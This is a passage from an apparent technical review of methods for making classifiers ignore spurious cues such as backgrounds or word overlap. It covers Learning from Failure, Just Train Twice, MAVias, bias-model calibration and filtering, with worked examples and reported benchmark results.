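Shuffled patches are the closest counterpart to the BagNet, since shuffling keeps the texture but destroys the overall shape. The selected patches were 14 pixels wide, so the network saw a 16 × 16 grid of patches in random order. This works for objects whose overall shape defines the class, but it would fail for a frog with a distinctive skin pattern, because the pattern survives the shuffling.

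The same idea works for text. A model needs word order to judge whether one sentence entails another, so *Nuisances via Negativa* shuffles groups of three words. Accuracy on HANS, the test set with misleading word overlap, was 63.6% with ordinary training, 66.7% with a product of experts whose biased model received shuffled sentences, and 66.3% with one whose biased model received the known cues. Hiding the first sentence helped less (64.5%) because it also hides the overlap between the sentences. A corruption has to leave the relevant cue intact, which is hard to ensure when nobody has identified the cue.

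### Restricting the training

The remaining restriction can be used when nobody knows how the cue and the signal differ in the input, because it assumes only that a network learns the cue first. *Echoes* (Hu, Tu and Sang, 2023) describes the two best-known methods of this kind, Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice.

Learning from Failure trains a biased network and a main network side by side. The biased network minimises the generalised cross-entropy

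(1 − p_y^q) / q

where p_y is its probability for the true label and q is a number between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p_y^q. With q = 0.7, the factor is 0.93 for an example that the network gets right with 90% confidence, and 0.20 for one whose true label gets only 10%. The biased network therefore learns mostly from examples that it already finds easy, which strengthens its reliance on the cue.

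Each example's weight in training the main network is

w = L_B / (L_B + L_M)

where L_B and L_M are the ordinary losses of the biased and main networks. Suppose the main network gives every true label 50%. If the biased network gives a cow on grass 95% and a cow on sand 5%, their weights are 0.07 and 0.81. The cow on sand counts about 12 times as much, compared with 19 times under exact weights.

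Just Train Twice uses a simpler rule for its second network. It trains the first network for only a limited time, then multiplies the second network's loss by a constant on every example the first network got wrong.

The right constant depends on the data. If the first network misclassifies exactly the 50 unusual photographs of cows and camels, a factor of 19 balances the collection. A factor of 100 would give them 84% of the total weight, so the ground would become a strong cue for the wrong animal. If the network also misclassifies 50 of the 950 usual photographs, perhaps because they are blurred, a factor of 19 is too small, because the ground would still match the animal for 66% of the weight.

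So the factor and the length of the first training need tuning, which probably explains why Just Train Twice did much worse on Waterbirds when it had few validation labels for b.

*Nuisances via Negativa* also tested whether corrupting the first network's input improves Just Train Twice. Without corruption, its own run of the method reached 86.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Training the first network on shuffled patches raised this to 89.0%, and three other corruptions gave between 87.0% and 88.2%. These gains are small and reported without standard errors. Random crops lowered accuracy to 75.0% and random noise to 71.0%, close to the 72.0% from ordinary training.

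Both methods also depend on timing, because a network that trains for long enough fits the bias-conflicting examples too. Hu and colleagues point out that stopping very early isn't a good solution, since the network may not have fully learned the cue. Their method, Echoes, makes the biased network gradually stop learning from the bias-conflicting examples. After each pass through the data, Echoes multiplies the weight of every misclassified example by a number α below 1, except in classes with a high error rate, which the network hasn't learned yet. The main network uses the inverse of these weights. With α = 0.5, an example that the biased network misclassifies after each of five passes has a weight of 1/32 in the biased network and 32 in the main network.

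Echoes relies on the cue being learnable from part of the data. Hu and colleagues checked this on CelebA, with smiling as the label and gender and age as the cues. When they trained a network on a fifth of the data instead of all of it, its accuracy on bias-aligned test images fell from 98.4% to 94.4%. On UrbanCars, which has two background cues, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 85.2%.

### How much the restriction matters

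Han and colleagues compared three biased models on Biased MNIST: the network limited to single pixels, a model given the true background without the digit, and an unrestricted copy of the main ResNet-18. They used each with ReBias and with their own earlier method, Greedy Gradient Ensemble (GGE).

For this kind of task, GGE amounts to ordinary training with each example weighted by 1 − b_y, where b_y is the biased model's probability for the true label. It trains the main model on the label minus that probability, so the loss on each example is −(1 − b_y) log p_y. Clark and colleagues tested the same weights on language. The table shows unbiased accuracy.

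| Method and biased model | 99.0% usual colour | 99.5% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.1% | 58.0% | 17.4% |
| ReBias, single pixels | 87.8% | 76.0% | 37.5% |
| ReBias, true background | 86.9% | 76.2% | 34.2% |
| ReBias, unrestricted copy | 85.8% | 77.3% | 38.4% |
| GGE, single pixels | 94.2% | 91.8% | 70.8% |
| GGE, true background | 94.5% | 91.3% | 66.0% |
| GGE, unrestricted copy | 80.8% | 72.5% | 42.7% |

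ReBias gained about as much from an unrestricted copy as from a network restricted to colour. This fits poorly with the argument that ReBias succeeds because G is carefully chosen. Perhaps on this dataset the model only needs to differ from a network that relies on colour, and almost any such network will do.

The weights did much better than ReBias when used with a network restricted to colour, but with an unrestricted copy they were hardly better than ordinary training at 99.0%. An unrestricted copy can also learn the digits, and then b_y no longer measures only the cue. The single-pixel network was as useful as the true background, so on this dataset a well-chosen restriction can replace the label for b.

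With the single-pixel network, GGE's weights lowered accuracy on biased test data from 99.8% to 86.8% at the 99.9% level. Han and colleagues reduced this loss by using the weights 1 − λb_y and raising λ gradually from 0 to 1 during training. Biased accuracy was then 99.3%, and unbiased accuracy was almost the same as before (70.7%).

### When the cue is not the easy feature

In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that equating simple features with biased ones is an assumption about the task, which fails if the task changes from recognising coloured digits to recognising their colours. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, Learning from Failure did lower accuracy when colour was the signal.

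Their own method assumes that a cue does harm only if a trained network's features represent it more strongly than the signal. In that case, bias-conflicting examples lie closer to the average of another class than to the average of their own. Suppose most circles are red and most stars are purple. If colour dominates the features, a purple circle lies closer to the average star than to the average circle.

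In their simplified model with two classes, the signal has strength 1, the cue has strength B, and a share ρ of the examples is bias-aligned. The bias-conflicting examples end up on the wrong side if

(2ρ − 1) B² > 1

For the cows and camels, ρ is 0.95, so the cue needs a strength of only about 1.05. If the signal is the stronger feature, no example lies on the wrong side, and the method leaves the class unchanged. That makes the method safer than Learning from Failure, which looks for a bias in every dataset. But a mislabelled example would also lie closer to the other class, so it could look like a bias-conflicting example.

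The method splits each class into the examples on the right and wrong sides. It averages the two groups with equal weight to estimate what the class average would be without the bias. It then learns a simple rescaling of the features that moves every example towards this average, and retrains the classifier on the rescaled features. The network that computes the original features stays fixed, so the procedure takes only a few minutes.

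Li and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy averaged 20% higher than with ordinary training across four image and text tasks and one medical dataset. But ordinary training is an easy baseline to beat. In the earlier comparison by Nam and colleagues, Just Train Twice, which used labels for b in validation, beat it by an average of 16 points on four datasets.

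## Naming visual cues with vision-language models

Debiasing with a biased stand-in doesn't require naming the cue. Vision-language models, which are trained on images and text, can instead produce the list of cues that Bahng and colleagues considered infeasible to compile. The list can come from a classifier's mistakes or from tags on every training image.

### Describing the mistakes

Bias-to-Text (B2T), from Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, starts with an ordinarily trained classifier and a validation set:

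1. A captioning network describes the images of each class that the classifier gets wrong.
2. A keyword program extracts up to 20 common words or phrases from these captions.
3. CLIP, the network pretrained on images and captions, scores each keyword a by how much better it fits the wrongly classified images of the class than the correctly classified ones: s(a) = sim(a, wrong) − sim(a, correct). Here sim is the average cosine similarity between the keyword's feature vector and the images' vectors.
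4. Keywords with a high score become group names. CLIP assigns each training image to the name that fits it best, and Group DRO trains a new classifier on the resulting groups.

In the waterbird class of the Waterbirds dataset, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "woods" scored 2.24. "Bird", which also appeared in the captions, scored −0.09 because it fits correctly and incorrectly classified images about equally well. "Bamboo" is more specific than the dataset's background label, "land".

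With the B2T groups, worst-group accuracy was 90.7% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA. Ordinary training reached 62.6% and 47.7%, and Group DRO with the true groups reached 89.9% and 90.0%, so the guessed groups worked as well as the true ones. On MetaShift photographs of cats and dogs, where the cue was an indoor or outdoor setting, B2T raised worst-group accuracy at the strongest bias from 37.5% to 51.6%, compared with 52.6% for the true groups.

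These results depended on more human knowledge than the four steps suggest. Kim and colleagues sorted the keywords into "land" and "water" for Waterbirds, and used the presence or absence of "man" for CelebA, so the final groups matched the ones the benchmarks' makers had defined. They also used validation labels for b to choose the training settings. They describe B2T as an aid and leave the final judgement to its users.

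B2T also needs enough mistakes to describe. The Waterbirds validation set has an unusually high proportion of waterbirds on land. With the training set's proportions, it would contain about 14, and the ordinary classifier would get only five or six of them wrong. If the bias were perfect in both sets, the classifier might make no mistakes at all.

Kim and colleagues also applied B2T to ImageNet, where nobody had supplied a list of cues, and found that a classifier tended to mistake ants for bees when the picture contained a flower. Other keywords pointed to wrong labels, such as bees labelled "fly". They did not use these keywords to train a debiased ImageNet classifier, so the ImageNet results show that B2T can find new cues but not that it can remove them.

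### Captioning only what the classifier looks at

A caption describes the whole image, including details that had no effect on the classifier's mistake. In *ViG-Bias*, Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024) therefore compute a heat map of the regions that contributed most to the classifier's decision and black out everything else before captioning. They reason that a biased classifier relies mostly on the cue. On CelebA, they found that the heat maps for bias-conflicting portraits overlapped more with the face, which reveals gender, than with the hair.

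Masking raised the average share of B2T's ten top-ranked images that belonged to the intended bias-conflicting group from 92% to 97% on Waterbirds and from 64% to 70% on CelebA, a gain of about half an image in ten. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 87.8% with the B2T groups to 91.0% with the groups from the masked version. But Kim and colleagues had reported 90.4% for B2T without masking, so the improvement may be much smaller than 3.2 points.

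Marani and colleagues also note that B2T's keywords reflect only the dominant cue for each class. They left B2T out of their discovery test on NICO++, a dataset where one class can have several cues.

### Following one photograph through MAVias

*MAVias* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) tags every training image and treats every tag that doesn't help to define the class as a possible bias, without waiting for a model to make mistakes. One of its examples is a photograph labelled "dog" from ImageNet9, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes.

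An image tagger with a vocabulary of 4,585 words gives the photograph ten tags: armchair, black, chair, couch, dog, neckband, pillow, red, sit and white. The language model GPT-4o then receives the class name and the tags, with instructions to return only the tags that describe the object itself, such as its parts, defining features and essential behaviour. MAVias removes the returned tags and keeps the rest, which here include the furniture, the neckband and the colours.

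A vision-language model turns the remaining tags into one feature vector, using a phrase like "a photo of armchair, black, chair, couch, neckband, pillow, red, white". A small trainable layer converts this vector into the same form as the main network's image features. The main network's final layer then computes nine class scores from the tags (z_tag) and nine from the photograph (z_main). Training fits the sum z_main + z_tag to the label "dog".

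Adding the two sets of scores makes this a product of experts. Suppose the tags alone give "dog" a probability of 60%, because many of the dogs in the dataset are indoors. The training signal for "dog" is then 0.4 at the start. For a dog photographed underwater, the tags might give "dog" only 5%. The signal is then 0.95, so the main network learns more from that photograph.

Unlike Clark and colleagues, MAVias trains both parts together, so either could take over the whole task. To prevent this, it adds a penalty proportional to

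½ (‖z_main‖ − λ‖z_tag‖)²

which keeps the main network's scores at about λ times the size of the tag scores, with λ between 0 and 1. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 93.7% with this penalty and 89.4% without it. After training, MAVias discards the tag branch and classifies images with the main network alone, so new images need no tags.

### Results

The next table compares MAVias with earlier methods on cues that the datasets' makers defined. The label in UrbanCars is the type of car, urban or country, and the cues are the background and another object in the scene. The last column shows how far accuracy falls when both cues point to the wrong type. Having two cues matters because a method can reduce a model's reliance on one while increasing its reliance on the other.

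| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, bias-conflicting examples | UrbanCars, fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method without bias labels | 88.7% | 84.9% | 40.1 points |
| Group DRO, with bias labels | 90.6% | – | 16.4 points |
| Best method with bias labels | 92.9% | 88.7% | 3.9 points |
| MAVias | 93.7% | 87.1% | 6.7 points |

The UrbanCars result is the most impressive, because MAVias had no labels for either cue and still came close to the best method that had them. On data with the training association, MAVias's accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 95.9% for Just Train Twice, the method with the 40.1-point fall. MAVias's lead over label-based methods on Waterbirds is too small to mean much. For CelebA, the main text gives hair colour as the label and gender as the cue, but the supplement reverses them, so it is unclear which task the figures are for.

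ImageNet9 is a better test of unlisted cues because nobody had defined any cues for it. Sarridis and colleagues used versions of its test images with the background changed or the object hidden. Spectral decoupling, an earlier method in the table, penalises large class scores and uses no information about cues.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling | MAVias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.7% | 98.2% | 96.9% |
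| Background from a random class | 85.1% | 88.9% | 89.6% |
| Background from the next class | 82.7% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| Object on black | 93.1% | 93.7% | 91.9% |
| Object's bounding box blacked out | 35.2% | 31.4% | 21.8% |
| Object's bounding box filled with background | 44.7% | 40.8% | 32.5% |

The last two rows have no object to recognise, so lower accuracy means less reliance on the background. MAVias clearly relied on it least. But when the object was visible on a different background, spectral decoupling achieved most of MAVias's gain without any tags. MAVias also penalises the size of the scores, which may account for some of its gain.

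MAVias was less accurate than ordinary training when the object appeared on a black background. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that the ordinarily trained network relies on biases in the object itself, such as its colour. However, an animal's colour can be real evidence of what it is, so MAVias may have suppressed some useful information.

ImageNet9 has nine classes, so these results don't show that the method would work for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Most of the comparisons also come from the method's own developers. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) later released *VB-Mitigator*, a shared code library containing MAVias and 11 other methods, which should make independent comparisons easier.

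### How complete the list is

A tagger with 4,585 words covers far more cues than a person would write down, but Sarridis and colleagues did not measure the more important quantity, the share of a dataset's cues that receive a tag. They did compare methods on groups formed from tags that an ordinary model seemed to exploit. MAVias had the highest worst-group accuracy on all three datasets, leading by 10.7 points on Waterbirds, 15.4 on UrbanCars and 35.2 on CelebA. Because the groups came from MAVias's own tags, the test favours MAVias and can't detect cues that the tagger missed.

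Shrinking the vocabulary gives a rough idea of what missing tags would do. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 91.1% with 30% of the words but 79.4% with 20%. The method probably still works after large cuts here because many words describe a land background, including "tree", "branch", "forest" and "bamboo". If only one word described a cue, removing that word would also remove the cue from the list.

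No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure the recall of tags for a classifier's biases. The nearest figures concern models that generate images from text. In *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), people judged which of ten suggested biases might affect the images for a prompt. The language model GPT-3 had proposed 87% of the societal biases they chose, such as gender, but only 54% of all the biases they chose. They could choose only from the ten suggestions, so the true recall may be lower. *MineTheGap* (2025) reports that OpenBias, a method that asks a language model for possible biases, proposed only 19 different ones for 200 prompts and missed others. But MineTheGap is a competing method, and its developers used it to select the prompts.

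The models that write the list can also be biased. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested 194 vision-language models and found that making them larger helped less when the biases were more complex. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (2024) found that making captions more detailed increased both gender bias and descriptions of things that weren't in the image. CLIP's scores may be biased too. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a caption measure based on CLIP can reward gendered wording even when it is inappropriate.

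Such errors would do the most harm if they followed the association in the training data, as when SSA's bias predictor misclassified many blond men as women.

### The language model draws the line

MAVias also uses a language model to decide what belongs to the signal. It instructs the model to treat textures, lighting and most colours as irrelevant unless they define the class. GPT-4o identified 79.0% of the tags that humans judged relevant for Waterbirds, 75.0% for CelebA and 71.7% for UrbanCars. MAVias therefore treated the remaining 21% to 28% as biases.

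On ImageNet9, the most common biased tags included "fur" for carnivores and "swim" for fish. The instructions count essential behaviour as relevant, so "swim" looks like a mistake. "Fur" is harder to judge, because it describes the animal itself but doesn't distinguish a carnivore from many other mammals. On Waterbirds, the choice of language model made little difference: worst-group accuracy was between 91.9% and 93.7% for five models. Waterbirds is an easy test, though, because few words describe both a bird and its background.

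### Many tags, few images

A long list of tags brings back the problem of empty groups. MAVias reduces this problem by encoding all of an image's tags in one feature vector instead of creating a group for each combination. A dog tagged "couch, pillow" and one tagged "armchair, blanket" should get similar vectors, so the tag branch can learn about a rare combination from more common ones. Multiplying probabilities also avoids the extreme weights that reweighting would give rare groups.

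But similar descriptions can't replace missing photographs. Of the 4,000 urban cars in the UrbanCars training set, 3,610 have both an urban background and an urban object, 380 have one of the two, and only 10 have neither. The tag branch correctly classified 98.4% of the cars with both and none of the cars with neither. If those 390 exceptions were missing, the tags could predict the label perfectly, and training would do little to make the main network learn what the car looks like.

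The shortage also affects testing. Sarridis and colleagues could not evaluate ImageNet9 by tag groups because several classes had fewer than four test images without a biased tag.

### Cues that have no name

Some cues don't match any word in the vocabulary. It includes the tag "sand", for example, but may have no tag for the difference between two kinds of sand. Sensor noise and file compression are even harder to name, because people often can't see them.

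However, networks can detect these cues. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, trained linear classifiers on the features of 47 image networks. With features from the best vision-language models, the classifiers identified which of six JPEG compression levels had been applied to an image with over 80% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. To test for traces of the camera, they hid the central 95% of each photograph, which removed almost all information about its subject. With features from some vision-language models, the classifier still picked the right manufacturer out of nine more than 30% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

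Ramos and colleagues found that these traces can also help or harm a classifier's object recognition, depending on how they are associated with the labels, and that vision-language models are the most sensitive to them. So the kind of model used to name cues is especially sensitive to some cues that it can't name. MAVias can't use this sensitivity because its tag branch receives only the words, not the image.

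ViG-Bias has the same gap for another reason. Noise and differences between cameras affect the whole image, so a heat map has no specific region to highlight. Marani and colleagues state that their method will not detect such cues. This matters for the hospital scanners discussed earlier, especially as Kim and colleagues expect captions to be less informative for medical images.

Occasionally a cue with no name gets a substitute name. When Kim and colleagues applied B2T to images with artificial frost, it returned "window", because the images looked like views through a frozen pane. The word could help find the frosted images, but it would also select ordinary pictures of windows. No one appears to have published a test of whether B2T or MAVias can remove a cue that has only a substitute name, or no name at all.

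An alternative is to find the cue first and name it later. *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier* (Li and Xu, 2021) uses a network that generates images from lists of numbers. The method searches for the direction of change in these numbers that most alters the classifier's predictions, with a penalty that keeps this direction separate from the one that changes the label itself. A person then looks at a series of generated images and names what changes, such as the age of a face. *ConceptScope* (2025) similarly learns visual concepts from the data, and a language model then describes them.

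Neither approach needs a vocabulary at the start. But Li and Xu's method works only if the generator can reproduce the cue and a person can see it, which rules out many compression traces. For those, the file's metadata may be more useful than a description. Many cameras store their model and settings with each photograph, but Ramos and colleagues note that most datasets don't include this information.

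## How a poor bias model spoils the debiasing, and how to detect it

The bias estimate will contain errors, whether it comes from labels, a restricted network or a list of tags. The harm depends on both the number of errors and which examples they affect. Suppose two bias predictors each label the background correctly in 95% of the 1,000 photographs of cows and camels.

The first predictor makes its mistakes at random. It labels about 24 of the 475 cows on grass "sand", along with about 24 of the 25 cows on sand, so half of the cows it labels "sand" stand on grass. Reweighting gives the cows labelled "sand" half of the total weight on cows, and half of this goes to cows on grass. Overall, cows on grass still get 75% of the weight, compared with 95% before reweighting and 50% with perfect labels.

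Soft weights don't help here. A cow labelled "sand" has a 50% probability of standing on sand, so its soft weight is the average of the correct weights 0.526 and 10. This is 5.26, the same weight that hard labels give. The problem remains because the main model receives the whole image and can still distinguish which of these cows stand on grass.

The next table shows how accurate a predictor with random errors has to be.

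| Accuracy of the predictor | Cows labelled "sand" that stand on sand | Weight on cows that stays on grass |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 84% |
| 95% | 50% | 75% |
| 99% | 84% | 58% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 51% |

The predictor's error rate has to be well below the share of bias-conflicting examples, which is 5% here. If only 1% of examples were bias-conflicting, a predictor with 99% accuracy would identify them no better than the one with 95% accuracy does here.

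The second predictor has learned to recognise the animal instead of the background. It predicts "grass" for every cow and "sand" for every camel, which is correct for 950 photographs. Each predicted background occurs with only one animal, so every photograph gets the same weight and reweighting changes nothing. The SSA predictor that misclassified blond men as women had a milder form of this problem.

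These two predictors have the same average accuracy, so telling them apart requires measuring accuracy within each group. The first is right 95% of the time in every group, while the second is right for all of the usual photographs and none of the unusual ones.

Missing some of the unusual photographs does less harm than labelling usual ones as unusual. Suppose a third predictor labels all the usual photographs correctly and recognises half of the unusual ones. Cows labelled "sand" are rarer, so each gets a weight of 20 instead of 10, and 49% of the weight on cows is on grass, which is almost the right share. However, the effective sample size is smaller, about 98 instead of 190. The result also depends on whether the recognised photographs are typical of the unusual ones. If the predictor recognises only bright, sunny sand, the weights will emphasise cows in sunshine.

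### A bias-only model with the wrong confidence

A bias-only model can use the right cue and still give the wrong probabilities for the label. Suppose it gives "cow" a probability of 99% on grass and 1% on sand, when the true figures are 95% and 5%. With weights of 1/p(y|b), a cow on sand gets a weight of 100 instead of 20. (These weights leave out the constant p(y), so they are twice as large as the earlier ones.) The 25 cows on sand then account for 84% of the total weight on cows, and sand becomes evidence for a cow. The effective sample size also falls from 190 to about 71.

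An underconfident bias model leaves part of the original association in place. If the model gives 90% and 10% instead, images of cows on grass still get 68% of the cow images' total weight.

Xiong and colleagues prove a theorem about such errors for two equally common labels, assuming that the signal and the cue are independent among examples with the same label. They consider all the inputs to which the bias-only model gives the same probability l for one label, and assume that the true p(y|b) for each is within ε of some value l₀. The calibration error is the gap between l and how often that label occurs among these inputs. Once this error exceeds a certain threshold, increasing it further never makes the debiased model agree more often with a prediction from the signal alone.

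The earlier photograph of a cow on grass shows why there is a threshold. The shape gave odds of 4 to 1 for "cow" and the grass 19 to 1, or 76 to 1 together. Dividing by the bias-only model's overconfident 99 to 1 leaves 0.77 to 1, so the debiased model answers "camel". A clearer cow, whose shape gives odds of 10 to 1, would still be classified as a cow, at 1.9 to 1. If every animal's shape gives odds of at least 4 to 1 one way or the other, the bias-only model's probability for "cow" on grass can be anywhere between 82.6% and 98.7% without changing any of the debiased model's answers.

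Calibration matters most when the signal is ambiguous, so Xiong and colleagues concentrated on language tasks, where people often disagree about the right label.

Their second theorem shows that, on biased data, the debiased model departs from the best answer exactly when the bias-only model overestimates that answer's probability given the whole input. For the cow on grass, the probability of "cow" given the whole image is 98.7%, but the overconfident bias-only model assigns it 99%, so the debiased model doesn't answer "cow". Overconfidence can therefore lower accuracy on both biased and unbiased data.

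### Does calibration help in practice?

Xiong and colleagues tested two ways of correcting a bias-only model's probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the model's scores by a single number T before converting them into probabilities, which changes its confidence but not its most likely label. Dirichlet calibration fits a linear transformation of the log-probabilities, which can change the most likely label too.

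One of the tasks was FEVER, where a model judges whether evidence supports a claim. The bias-only model received the claim without the evidence. The test set, FEVER-Symmetric, breaks the association between the wording of claims and the answers. The other main test was HANS, where the bias-only model used word overlap and was trained on MultiNLI.

To measure calibration, Xiong and colleagues sorted the predictions for each label into bins and averaged the gaps between predicted probability and observed frequency. Dirichlet calibration reduced this error from 7.11 to 1.73 percentage points on FEVER and from 9.83 to 4.47 for the word-overlap model. Temperature scaling reduced it only to 6.23 and 7.70.

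The table shows accuracy on the two test sets, averaged over five runs. DRiFt is a variant of the product of experts that combines the models' raw scores. Ordinary training scored 56.5% on FEVER-Symmetric and 61.2% on HANS.

| Method | FEVER-Symmetric: uncalibrated | Temperature | Dirichlet | HANS: uncalibrated | Temperature | Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | 62.0% | 63.3% | 65.9% | 68.1% | 69.1% | 70.7% |
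| DRiFt | 62.3% | 63.5% | 65.7% | 66.5% | 69.7% | 69.8% |
| Inverse weights | 60.8% | 61.5% | 63.8% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Learned-Mixin | 59.8% | 60.0% | 61.5% | 65.5% | 63.2% | 62.7% |

With the product of experts, the gain of 3.9 points on FEVER-Symmetric is fairly reliable, since it is about three times the standard deviation between runs. On HANS, the uncalibrated product of experts had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so a gain of 2.6 points could be chance.

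Some of the gains may also come from the bias-only models becoming more accurate, rather than better calibrated. Dirichlet calibration raised their accuracy from 60.6% to 62.7% on FEVER and from 54.8% to 69.9% for the word-overlap model. Temperature scaling, which leaves accuracy unchanged, gained only 1.3 points on FEVER-Symmetric and 1.0 on HANS with the product of experts. But it also corrected less of the calibration error, so the experiment can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of calibration.

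Learned-Mixin got worse on HANS after calibration. It learns how much weight to give the bias-only model, so the theory for the other methods doesn't apply to it.

The second theorem fits the results better. The word-overlap model was overconfident, and calibrating it with the Dirichlet method raised the accuracy of the product of experts on ordinary MultiNLI data from 82.8% to 84.1%. A hypothesis-only model was underconfident, and calibrating it lowered the accuracy on the same data from 83.2% to 82.7%.

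Calibration made little difference for images. Xiong and colleagues used a BagNet as the bias-only model on the nine-class version of ImageNet. With the product of experts, unbiased accuracy was 94.3% without calibration, 94.5% with temperature scaling and 94.3% with Dirichlet calibration. The corresponding accuracies on ImageNet-A were 31.8%, 31.9% and 30.5%. They suggest that the signal in images is clear enough for the method to tolerate calibration errors, since people rarely dispute whether a picture shows a bird or an elephant. The test may also have been too insensitive to show a difference, for reasons discussed below.

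Anyone can check calibration without labels for b by comparing the model's probabilities with the known labels y, preferably on data that the model was not trained on. However, a well-calibrated model can still be useless for debiasing. If cows and camels are equally common, a model that gives each animal 50% for every photograph is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always gives the correct animal 100%, but each weights all photographs equally.

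Errors can also cancel out. Suppose cows make up 95% of the animals on lush grass and 85% of those on dry grass, and the two kinds of grass are equally common. A model that gives "cow" a probability of 90% on both would pass the check but be wrong about each. The ε in the theorem measures this variation.

### When the biased model learns from the exceptions

A biased model trained on the whole dataset may also fit the bias-conflicting examples, and its predictions then no longer reflect only the cue.

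In the earlier example of Learning from Failure, a cow on sand got a weight of 0.81 because the biased network gave the label "cow" a probability of only 5%. If the biased network has memorised this photograph and gives "cow" 90%, the weight falls to 0.13, not much more than the 0.07 for a cow on grass.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) measured how a poor bias model harms debiasing in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*. They first compared two biased networks within Learning from Failure, on datasets where 1% of the examples were bias-conflicting. One network trained in the usual way, with the generalised cross-entropy, and the other learned from true labels for the cue. The network trained in the usual way had higher unbiased accuracy, which is a bad sign in a biased network because it means the network has learned some of the signal. It also produced a smaller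 difference in weight between bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples, and the main network did worse.

They then removed known bias-conflicting examples from the biased network's training data, but still trained the main network on everything. The next table shows the main network's unbiased accuracy on coloured digits, BFFHQ (portraits labelled by age, with gender as the cue) and Dogs & Cats (with colour as the cue).

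| Bias-aligned examples kept | Bias-conflicting examples kept | Coloured digits | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.5% | 62.1% | 53.1% |
| 100% | 60% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| 100% | 20% | 81.6% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| 60% | 20% | 75.8% | 75.9% | 63.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 63.2% | 69.1% | 60.8% |

Removing four fifths of the bias-conflicting examples raised accuracy by 17 to 26 points, although these examples were only 1% of the data. Removing bias-aligned examples as well undid much of the gain, because the biased network learns the cue from them. A filter that discards every doubtful example would therefore be a poor solution.

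Without labels for b, the filter has to be a biased model. Lee and colleagues train five networks for 1,000 steps each, compared with 50,000 for the final training. They treat an example as bias-conflicting if at least three of the five networks give its label a probability below 99%. The biased network in Learning from Failure then trains only on the remaining examples.

They use several networks because one cue can have many visible parts. For gender, heat maps showed that one network relied mostly on the lips and another on the hairstyle. Using five networks instead of one also reduced the standard deviation of the results on Dogs & Cats from 6.6 points to 1.1.

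The next table shows how well the filter worked and gives the unbiased accuracy of Learning from Failure with and without it. BAR contains photographs of actions, and the background is the cue.

| Dataset | Bias-aligned examples kept | Bias-conflicting examples kept | Accuracy without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 99.96% | 1.4% | 76.8% | 81.2% |
| BFFHQ | 92.2% | 24.4% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
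| Dogs & Cats | 88.6% | 9.5% | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| BAR | 98.4% | 51.4% | 70.2% | 73.4% |

The filter worked worst on BAR, the dataset with real backgrounds, where it missed about half of the bias-conflicting examples. The gain in accuracy was also smallest there. This may be partly because BAR is small and the networks for it were pretrained, so they may have recognised many of the actions from the start.

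All these accuracies are probably somewhat too high, because Lee and colleagues report the best accuracy each network reached on the unbiased test set during training, which amounts to using the test set to decide when to stop. The gains from the filter are more trustworthy than the absolute figures, since they chose the accuracies the same way with and without it.

### Removing one cue and strengthening another

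A biased model may also capture only one of several cues. In the earlier example, reweighting by the ground left the fence associated with cows. A network that can no longer use the ground may then rely more on the fence.

*Mining bias-target Alignment from Voronoi Cells* (Nahon, Nguyen and Tartaglione, 2023) reports a clear case of this with Multi-Color MNIST, where the left and right halves of each digit's background have different colours. In the training set, the left colour is the usual one for the digit in 99% of images, and the right colour is the usual one in 95%. The table shows test accuracy according to which of the two colours is unusual.

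| Method | Neither unusual | Only left unusual | Only right unusual | Both unusual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.0% | 27.5% | 97.1% | 5.2% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 99.6% | 98.6% | 4.7% | 5.1% | 52.0% |
| EIIL | 100.0% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 10.9% | 69.7% |
| Nahon and colleagues | 100.0% | 77.5% | 90.9% | 24.1% | 73.1% |

A network trained in the ordinary way relies mostly on the left colour, which is the stronger cue. Learning from Failure removed almost all of this dependence, but its main network relied on the right colour instead. Testing only on images with an unusual left colour would have made it seem that the method had solved the problem.

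The switch happens because the biased network learns the left colour, which leads the main network to give more weight to images with an unusual left colour. If the two colours vary independently for each digit, 95% of these images still have the usual right colour, and using it is the easiest way to classify them. Only about 30 of the 60,000 training images would have two unusual colours.

The method of Nahon and colleagues instead estimates whether an example conflicts with whatever the network currently relies on. It trains an ordinary network and, after each pass through the data, measures how far the misclassified examples lie, on average, from their true class's region of the feature space. When this distance is greatest, it treats the misclassified examples as bias-conflicting. If a share ρ of a class is classified correctly at that point, those examples get the weight 1/ρ and the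 others get 1/(1 − ρ). For the cows and camels, these would be the exact weights if the network misclassified only the 50 unusual photographs. A penalty also discourages the main network from encoding the first network's wrong answers.

This spread the improvement more evenly over the two colours, but accuracy was only 24.1% when both were unusual. The estimate also becomes unstable when exceptions are very rare. On Biased MNIST with a 99.9% association, accuracy was 58.7%, with a standard deviation of 21.8 points over three runs. Lowering the learning rate of the network that finds the exceptions raised accuracy to 72.6% and reduced the standard deviation to 11.6 points.

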